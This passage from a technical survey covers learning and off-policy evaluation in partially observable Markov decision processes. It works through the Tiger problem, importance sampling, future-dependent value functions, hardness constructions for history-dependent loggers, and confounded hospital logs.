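If the chosen model is right about its policy, the agent earns the reward the model predicts, which is at least the true optimum when the true model is still on the list. If the model is wrong, the observations are evidence against it. In the lock, the chosen model can be wrong about a million times, because each failure rules out only one combination. With a revealing sensor, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best policy is proportional to 1/ε² times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the number of steps and 1/α.

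*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020) gave an earlier guarantee of this kind, but only for problems with no more states than observations. The m-step version removes that limit, but the agent has to try random actions to see what they reveal, so the bound grows with Aᵐ. Liu and colleagues prove that some problems need at least on the order of Aᵐ⁻¹ episodes. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) obtains a polynomial guarantee for the same class with an algorithm that works on predictive states. These guarantees bound the number of episodes, not the computing time. Step 2 requires planning in many candidate models, and a direct implementation takes exponential time.

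These guarantees concern the quality of a policy in episodes that restart. An agent that learns from one long run without restarts usually needs the model itself, to update its belief and to plan again for new goals. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far a fitted model's probabilities can be from the true ones, given how well the model fits the data. The bound also covers problems with more states than observations, which previously had no such guarantee from a finite amount of data. A good fit alone doesn't ensure accurate probabilities, since Shaw and colleagues constructed two different POMDPs that no data can distinguish.

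When there are at least as many observations as states, Zhang and colleagues assume that the sensor is revealing and that the data come from an agent that keeps returning to every state and sometimes takes each action after each observation. They also assume that no action erases the differences between beliefs, although they can relax this assumption. The Tiger problem violates the strict form of this assumption, because opening a door places the tiger at random whatever the agent believed before. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an agent must recover the model accurately to act almost optimally in problems with no fixed end.

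## Evaluating a policy with a model, by simulation and from logs

Often a designer has a policy and wants to know how much reward it will earn. If the model is known and the policy has a small memory, the designer can compute the answer exactly. With a simulator, or permission to run the policy, the designer can estimate it by averaging the reward over trial runs. Off-policy evaluation is the hardest case, because the designer must work out what the target policy would have earned using only data from another policy, the logger.

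### Solving for the value exactly

Suppose the agent keeps a memory z with finitely many values, updates it to φ(z, a, o) after action a and observation o, and picks actions with probabilities π(a | z). Since the hidden state and the memory together form a Markov chain, the policy's value from each pair (s, z) satisfies

V(s, z) = Σₐ π(a | z) [r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′, a) V(s′, φ(z, a, o))], with the inner sum over s′ and o

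Each pair has one linear equation, with no maximum because the policy already fixes the actions. The policy's value is the average of V over the possible starting pairs. Sinha and Mahajan trace this formula to Platzman's 1977 thesis and note that several researchers have since rediscovered it.

Take the Tiger problem with γ = 0.95 and the policy that opens a door when one side leads by two growls. The memory is the lead, from −2 to 2, so two tiger positions and five leads give ten equations. By symmetry, only the number of correct growls minus the number of wrong ones matters. Call this k, and let Vₖ be the value at k. The agent doesn't know k, but the evaluator can still use it:

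V₀ = −1 + 0.95 (0.85 V₁ + 0.15 V₋₁)

V₁ = −1 + 0.95 (0.85 V₂ + 0.15 V₀)

V₋₁ = −1 + 0.95 (0.85 V₀ + 0.15 V₋₂)

V₂ = 10 + 0.95 V₀

V₋₂ = −100 + 0.95 V₀

The agent opens the safe door at k = 2 and the tiger's door at k = −2, and either action resets the problem. Substituting the last two equations into the middle two gives V₁ = 7.075 + 0.9096 V₀ and V₋₁ = −15.25 + 0.9429 V₀. The first equation then becomes V₀ = 2.540 + 0.8689 V₀, so V₀ is about 19.37. The other values are V₁ ≈ 24.70, V₋₁ ≈ 3.01, V₂ ≈ 28.40 and V₋₂ ≈ −81.60.

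The same method evaluates any other threshold. Opening a door after a single growl has a value of −73.6 from the start, and waiting for a lead of three growls has a value of 16.3.

Like the belief, the computed value depends on the accuracy of the model. If growls come from the correct side only 65% of the time, the same policy is worth −75.3, not 19.37. The method also needs a manageable number of pairs of hidden state and memory value. A million hidden states and 100 memory values give 100 million equations, and a recurrent network's memory has far too many possible values to list.

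### Averaging simulated returns

With a simulator or the real environment, the evaluator can estimate a policy's value without solving any equations, by running the policy n times from the start and averaging the returns. If every return lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of an error of ε or more by 2 exp(−2nε²). To bound that chance at 5%, the evaluator needs ln(40)/(2ε²) episodes, which is about 740 for ε = 0.05 and about 18,400 for ε = 0.01.

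These numbers depend on the spread of the returns, but not on the number of hidden states, the length of an episode or the kind of memory the policy has. In the Tiger problem, the discounted return of the lead-of-two policy has a standard deviation of about 30, mostly because about 3% of the doors it opens have the tiger behind them. Estimating its value to within 1 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,500 runs, each long enough for later rewards to be negligible.

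### Reweighting logged episodes

A hospital can't run a treatment policy a few hundred times just to see how patients fare, but it may have years of records. Importance sampling is the standard way to use such logs. Let π(a | h) be the target's probability of action a after history h, and μ(a | h) the logger's. The probability of an episode is a product of factors from the environment and factors from the policy. The environment's factors are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio:

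W = the product over all steps of π(a | h) / μ(a | h)

Multiplying each logged return by its weight W and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the evaluated policy's value. The evaluator doesn't need a model or the hidden states, and both the logging policy and the evaluated policy may depend on the whole history.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three conditions for evaluating a policy from logs. The same actions must bring the same rewards whichever policy chose them. The logging policy must have some chance of taking any action that the target policy might take. The logging policy's choices must not depend on anything relevant that the log leaves out. The survey also notes that weighting each reward only by the ratios up to its own step makes the estimate less noisy.

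Multiplying the per-step probability ratios can leave few episodes with nonzero weight. Suppose the target policy always picks one particular action at each step, while the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. After 20 steps, a logged episode matches the target with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. Matching episodes get a weight of about a million and all others get zero. Even a log of a million episodes has a 39% chance of containing no match. If the logging policy instead chose the target's action with probability 0.9 at each step, about one episode in eight would match.

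In an ordinary MDP, evaluators can avoid the product of action ratios because the logging policy only needs to visit the same states and actions as the target policy, in any order. Treating the history as the state doesn't give a POMDP this advantage, because the ratio between the two policies' probabilities of reaching a history is the same product, as Zhang and Jiang (2024) point out in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*. An evaluator would like to compare how often the two policies visit each hidden state, but the log doesn't contain hidden states.

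### Future-dependent value functions

Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, use later observations as a stand-in for the hidden state. In their setting the agent sees an observation of the current state before it acts, and both policies are memoryless, so they use only that observation. Let f be the logged future: the current observation and the next few actions and observations. A future-dependent value function g satisfies, for every hidden state s,

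E[g(f) | s] = V(s)

where V(s) is the target's value from s and the average is over futures that the logger produces. So g doesn't have to be right about any single future, only on average in each state.

For example, a machine is good or bad, and the target policy's value is 1 from the good state and 0 from the bad one. A light shows green for good or red for bad, and is right 75% of the time. If g(green) = 1.5 and g(red) = −0.5, the average of g in each state equals that state's value, although neither number is itself the value of a state. The average is 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1 in the good state and 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0 in the bad one.

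The definition refers to an unobserved state, but Uehara and colleagues turn it into an equation about logged quantities. Let w = π(a | o)/μ(a | o) be the ratio for the current action only, and let f′ be the future from the next step.

1. The target's value satisfies V(s) = E[w (r + γV(s′)) | s]. The average is over the logger's actions, and w corrects for the difference in the current one.
2. Given the next state s′, the future f′ doesn't depend on the current observation or action, so the average of g(f′) can replace V(s′). The average of g(f) can replace V(s). This gives E[w (r + γg(f′)) − g(f) | s] = 0.
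3. Given s, the past h doesn't affect anything that follows, because the logger has no memory. Averaging the last equation over the states that are possible after h gives

E[w (r + γg(f′)) − g(f) | h] = 0

Every quantity in the final equation is in the log, and the equation contains only one action ratio, so it avoids multiplying ratios over the whole episode. The target policy's value is then the average of g over futures from the start of an episode.

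The argument must also work in reverse, because the evaluator finds a function that satisfies the last equation and needs it to satisfy the one in step 2. It does if histories are varied enough that any error averaging to zero after every history must be zero in every state. Uehara and colleagues also assume that a suitable g exists, and that the logger sometimes visits every state and takes every action that the target would.

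To find g from data, one might look for the function whose squared errors are smallest. But the error in a single logged step includes chance variation in the reward and the next future, and squaring it would favour functions that hide the variation. Their estimator therefore adds a second function ξ of the history, and chooses g to minimise, and ξ to maximise, the average of

[w (r + γg(f′)) − g(f)] ξ(h) − λ ξ(h)²

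For a given history, the best ξ(h) is the average error divided by 2λ. The maximum is then the square of the average error, divided by 4λ, which no longer includes the chance variation. Both functions can be neural networks.

### When the futures and the histories are informative enough

Removing the product from the equation doesn't guarantee a small error, because g can itself contain the product. One valid choice of g is the sum of the remaining rewards multiplied by all the remaining action ratios, which is importance sampling again. The obvious alternative is to solve the definition as a system of linear equations by the standard method. Zhang and Jiang show that this can also lead to an exponentially large bound when observations and actions are fairly random, and they give two conditions that rule this out.

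Outcome coverage concerns how well the future reveals the hidden state. If the light on the machine is right only 55% of the time, g has to be 5.5 for green and −4.5 for red, and an average of such numbers is much noisier than with a more reliable light. In general, suppose an observer who thinks all hidden states equally likely sees a future produced from state s. The average probabilities the observer then gives to each state form row s of a table. With the 75% light, they are 5/8 for the true state and 3/8 for the other. If the rows of the table are far from identical, g can stay small. A convenient measure is the size of the table's inverse, which is 1 if futures identify the state, 4 for the 75% light, 100 for the 55% light and infinite for a light that is right half the time. A longer future may help by giving more evidence about the state.

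Belief coverage requires the beliefs produced by logged histories to vary in the directions that matter for the target policy. If every logged history left the two machine conditions equally likely, a function g that was too high by 1 in one state and too low by 1 in the other would still satisfy the observable equation. When histories identify the state, the condition depends on how much more often the target policy visits a state than the logging policy does. If the target policy is in some state half the time and the logging policy is there 10% of the time, the ratio is 5, however long the episode is.

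With both conditions, a bounded ratio for single actions and function classes that are rich enough, Zhang and Jiang bound the error by a constant times

H² (C_F + 1) √(C_B C_A log(N/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps; C_F, C_B and C_A measure outcome coverage, belief coverage and the action ratio, respectively; N is the number of pairs of candidate functions; and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For fixed coverage, the number of episodes needed grows at most as H⁴, which is a lot of data for long episodes but isn't exponential in H.

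The theorem covers only memoryless targets. Uehara and colleagues extend the method to targets that use a short window, as many practical agents do, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the window grows. Most of the policies that POMDP theory recommends, including the lead-of-two policy for the Tiger problem, depend on more of the past than a short window covers.

### Targets that use the history

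*Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) shows when a polynomial number of episodes is enough for such targets. It distinguishes model-free methods, which look up the target's actions only at histories in the log, from model-based ones, which fit a POMDP to the log and run the target inside it. It also separates problems in which each observation alone gives enough information about the hidden state from those in which only the rest of the episode does. The table shows where a polynomial number is enough, assuming action and belief coverage in every cell.

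| Logger | Target | Model-free | Model-based, informative observations | Model-based, informative futures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Memoryless | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memoryless | Uses the history | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the history | Uses the history | No | Yes | Open in 2025 |

The negative results for model-free methods follow from a simple problem. There are two actions, L and R, and only the last one affects the reward, which is 1 for L and 0 for R. The logging policy chooses between them with equal probability at every step. One target policy always plays L. The other does the same, except that it plays R on the last move if it has played only L before. The first earns 1 and the second earns 0, but they agree after every history that contains an R. A method that checks the targets' actions only on the logged histories therefore can't tell them apart until the log contains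 an episode with L on every move before the last. With 20 steps, that happens in about one episode in 520,000. The environment is fully known and fully observed, so simulating each target once in the model would give its value.

The model-based method that achieves the positive results starts from a list of candidate POMDPs, discards those in which observations (or futures) carry too little information about the hidden state, and picks the candidate under which the log was most probable. It then evaluates the target policy in that candidate, for example by simulation. The logging policy can be memoryless even if the target has a long memory, because the log is needed only to identify the environment, and the target runs with its memory inside the fitted model.

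Zhang and Jiang's guarantee requires every model on the list, not only the true environment, to meet the informativeness condition. Suppose the true environment has one hidden state at each step before the last, but the listed models use the whole sequence of past actions as their hidden state. One of them can match the true environment's observations exactly, and another can differ from it only after an unbroken run of R. If the target policy always plays R, the evaluator must choose correctly between the two, which again takes exponentially many episodes. Filtering the list doesn't help here, because it removes both models. If every listed model meets the condition and the logger is memoryless, the list need not include the true environment, only a model whose observable behaviour is close to the true environment's.

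### A logger with memory

*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, September 2026) settled the open case in the negative. Jajoo also checked the main results in the proof-checking language Lean. The proof uses a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each step the agent can continue, pass through an upper gate that puts it in lane 0, or pass through a lower gate that puts it in lane 1. Continuing keeps the agent in its current lane, except on the first step, when it leads to lane 0 in one version of the environment and to lane 1 in the other. The agent sees nothing until the end, when it earns 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1.

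The target always continues, so its value is 1/4 in one version and 3/4 in the other. The evaluator knows both versions in full and only has to find out which is real. The logger picks its first action at random, then tends to repeat itself:

| What the logger remembers | Continue | Upper gate | Lower gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate so far | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Last gate was the upper one | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
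| Last gate was the lower one | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

This log passes all the tests. The logger takes every action with probability at least 1/6. After the first step, it is in each lane with probability at least 1/3, and in each version its past actions determine the lane, which gives belief coverage. Its future actions also give information about the lane. For instance, in the version where the first continue leads to lane 0, the logger can be in lane 1 only if its last gate was the lower one, so it takes the lower gate next with probability 2/3, compared with 1/6 when it is in lane 0. The three coverage constants are at most 6, 3 and about 3.9 for any number of steps.

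Yet almost all the data are useless for telling the two versions apart. Once the logger has passed through a gate, the most recent gate determines the lane, so the rest of the episode has the same distribution in both versions. Only an episode in which the logger continues at every step carries information about the first transition, and for H steps this happens with probability (1/3)(2/3)ᴴ⁻². Any method that estimates the value to within 1/8 must distinguish the versions, which requires several such episodes. The number of logged episodes therefore has to grow as (3/2)ᴴ, regardless of the method or how much computation it uses.

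The best method is to discard every episode with a gate and check whether the reward is more often 1 or 0 in the rest. The table shows how many episodes this method needs in order to be right 90% of the time.

| Steps | Informative episodes | Logged episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 7 | 43 |
| 8 | 1 in 34 | 219 |
| 12 | 1 in 173 | 1,110 |
| 16 | 1 in 876 | 5,618 |
| 20 | 1 in 4,434 | 28,441 |
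| 24 | 1 in 22,445 | 143,982 |

In every row the log contains about 6.4 informative episodes on average. Jajoo simulated 512 datasets for each row, and the method failed in 8.6% to 10.2% of them, consistent with the exact calculation. Seven episodes from the target itself would be enough at any length. Four episodes from the original logger would be enough if the log recorded the lane after the first step.

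The positive results fail here because a hidden state no longer determines the distribution of what follows it in the log. In the version where continuing leads to lane 0, the first continue and the upper gate both put the logger in lane 0, but the logger will probably continue again in the first case and take the upper gate again in the second. Adding the logger's memory to the hidden state fixes this, because the logger's action probabilities then depend only on the current larger state. But one of the larger states is "no gate so far", which the logger almost never occupies late in a long episode, so belief coverage fails instead, with a constant of at least 22,445 at 24 steps.

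The lane is visible only through the logger's own habits, but evaluation from logs can also be hard when observations alone are informative about the hidden state. *Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example. There, too, a reset erases the evidence that the target's value depends on, but the logger chooses the reset using a memory correlated with the old state, and the next observation depends on that choice. The number of episodes needed grows as 4ᴴ⁻¹. With ten steps and a log of 50,000 episodes, any estimator still has at least a 3/8 chance, in one of the two possible environments, of being wrong by more than 1/8.

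These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and Jajoo doesn't present the corridor as a typical navigation task. But their elements are common in practice, since operators restart machines when they suspect a fault, and a restart can destroy the evidence of what would have happened without it.

### Structure that restores guarantees

One solution is to limit how much the policies remember. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, assume that the action probabilities of both the target policy and the logging policy depend almost entirely on the last T steps, where T grows slowly as the approximation gets finer. The log then has to cover combinations of hidden state and recent window, not whole histories. With two actions and two observations, there are only about 1,000 possible five-step windows, however long the episode is. The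 analysis places no forgetting condition on the environment, because the difficulty with memory comes from the policies.

Jajoo's logger violates the assumption because it keeps the last gate in memory through any number of continues. Two episodes can therefore match over their last 50 steps and still differ in what the logger does next. This happens with only three memory values, so a small memory does not necessarily fade.

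Zhu and Lu also have a result for evaluation methods that treat the history, or the belief, as the state. They assume that the target policy acts similarly at similar beliefs and that its value changes smoothly with the belief. They then group nearby beliefs, and the log has to cover the groups. The method they analyse needs two independent samples of what follows the same belief, which an ordinary log doesn't supply. The error also shrinks slowly. In their example for this method it shrinks as the eighth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes 256 times as much data. In the example with forgetting policies it shrinks as the fourth root, so halving it takes 16 times as much.

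Luo and colleagues propose a condition that allows the logging policy to have a long memory. It requires a function of the future whose average equals the target policy's value given both the hidden state and the history, whereas Uehara and colleagues condition only on the state. The same function must work in every candidate environment, and its average square must be bounded. The number of episodes needed is then polynomial for a memoryless target policy. In a variant of their hard construction, a function whose average is correct given the state alone has an average square below 2,660, but the average square of any function that is also correct given each history grows as 4ᴴ⁻².

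Better logging is a more practical remedy. Luo and colleagues study adding one sensor reading per episode. If the sensor's accuracy is known, readings taken before the first reset are the best use of the budget. If the sensor has an unknown bias, the number of episodes needed still grows exponentially with H when all readings are taken then, because a biased sensor and a different environment can produce the same readings. Some readings taken after a reset, when the distribution of the state is known, calibrate the sensor. With a fixed budget for both kinds of reading, the number of episodes needed no longer depends on H.

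### Loggers that saw the hidden state

So far we have assumed that the log records everything used to choose the actions. Doctors, drivers and traders often act on information that isn't recorded. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, but the records don't show which ones. A drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% for severe cases and from 90% to 95% for mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. In the records, 59% of treated patients recover and 78% of untreated ones, so the drug appears to do harm. In fact, 72.5% of patients would recover if everyone were treated, compared with 60% if no one were. Importance sampling from these records has the same bias. The doctors treat half of all patients, so each treated patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimated recovery rate for treating everyone is 59%.

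Tennenholtz and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, treat the hidden state as a confounder, a cause of both the actions and the outcomes. Because past and future are independent given the hidden state, observations before and after a decision act as two separate noisy measurements of what the logger saw. If both vary enough, the evaluator can correct for the hidden state without observing it. Bennett and Kallus also work on this problem. Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, extend the idea from small tables to large or continuous observation spaces with bridge functions, which link the target's value to the distribution of the logged data much as future-dependent value functions do. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric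 Models* (2022) lets the logger use both recorded and unrecorded variables, and uses similar proxies to identify the target's value.

These methods don't replace the ones for ordinary logs. Uehara and colleagues point out that the confounded approach of Tennenholtz and of Shi needs a logger that acts on the hidden state alone, because a logger that reacts to its noisy observations breaks the independence that the correction relies on. An evaluator therefore has to know what the logger could see before choosing a method, and the log may not record this.
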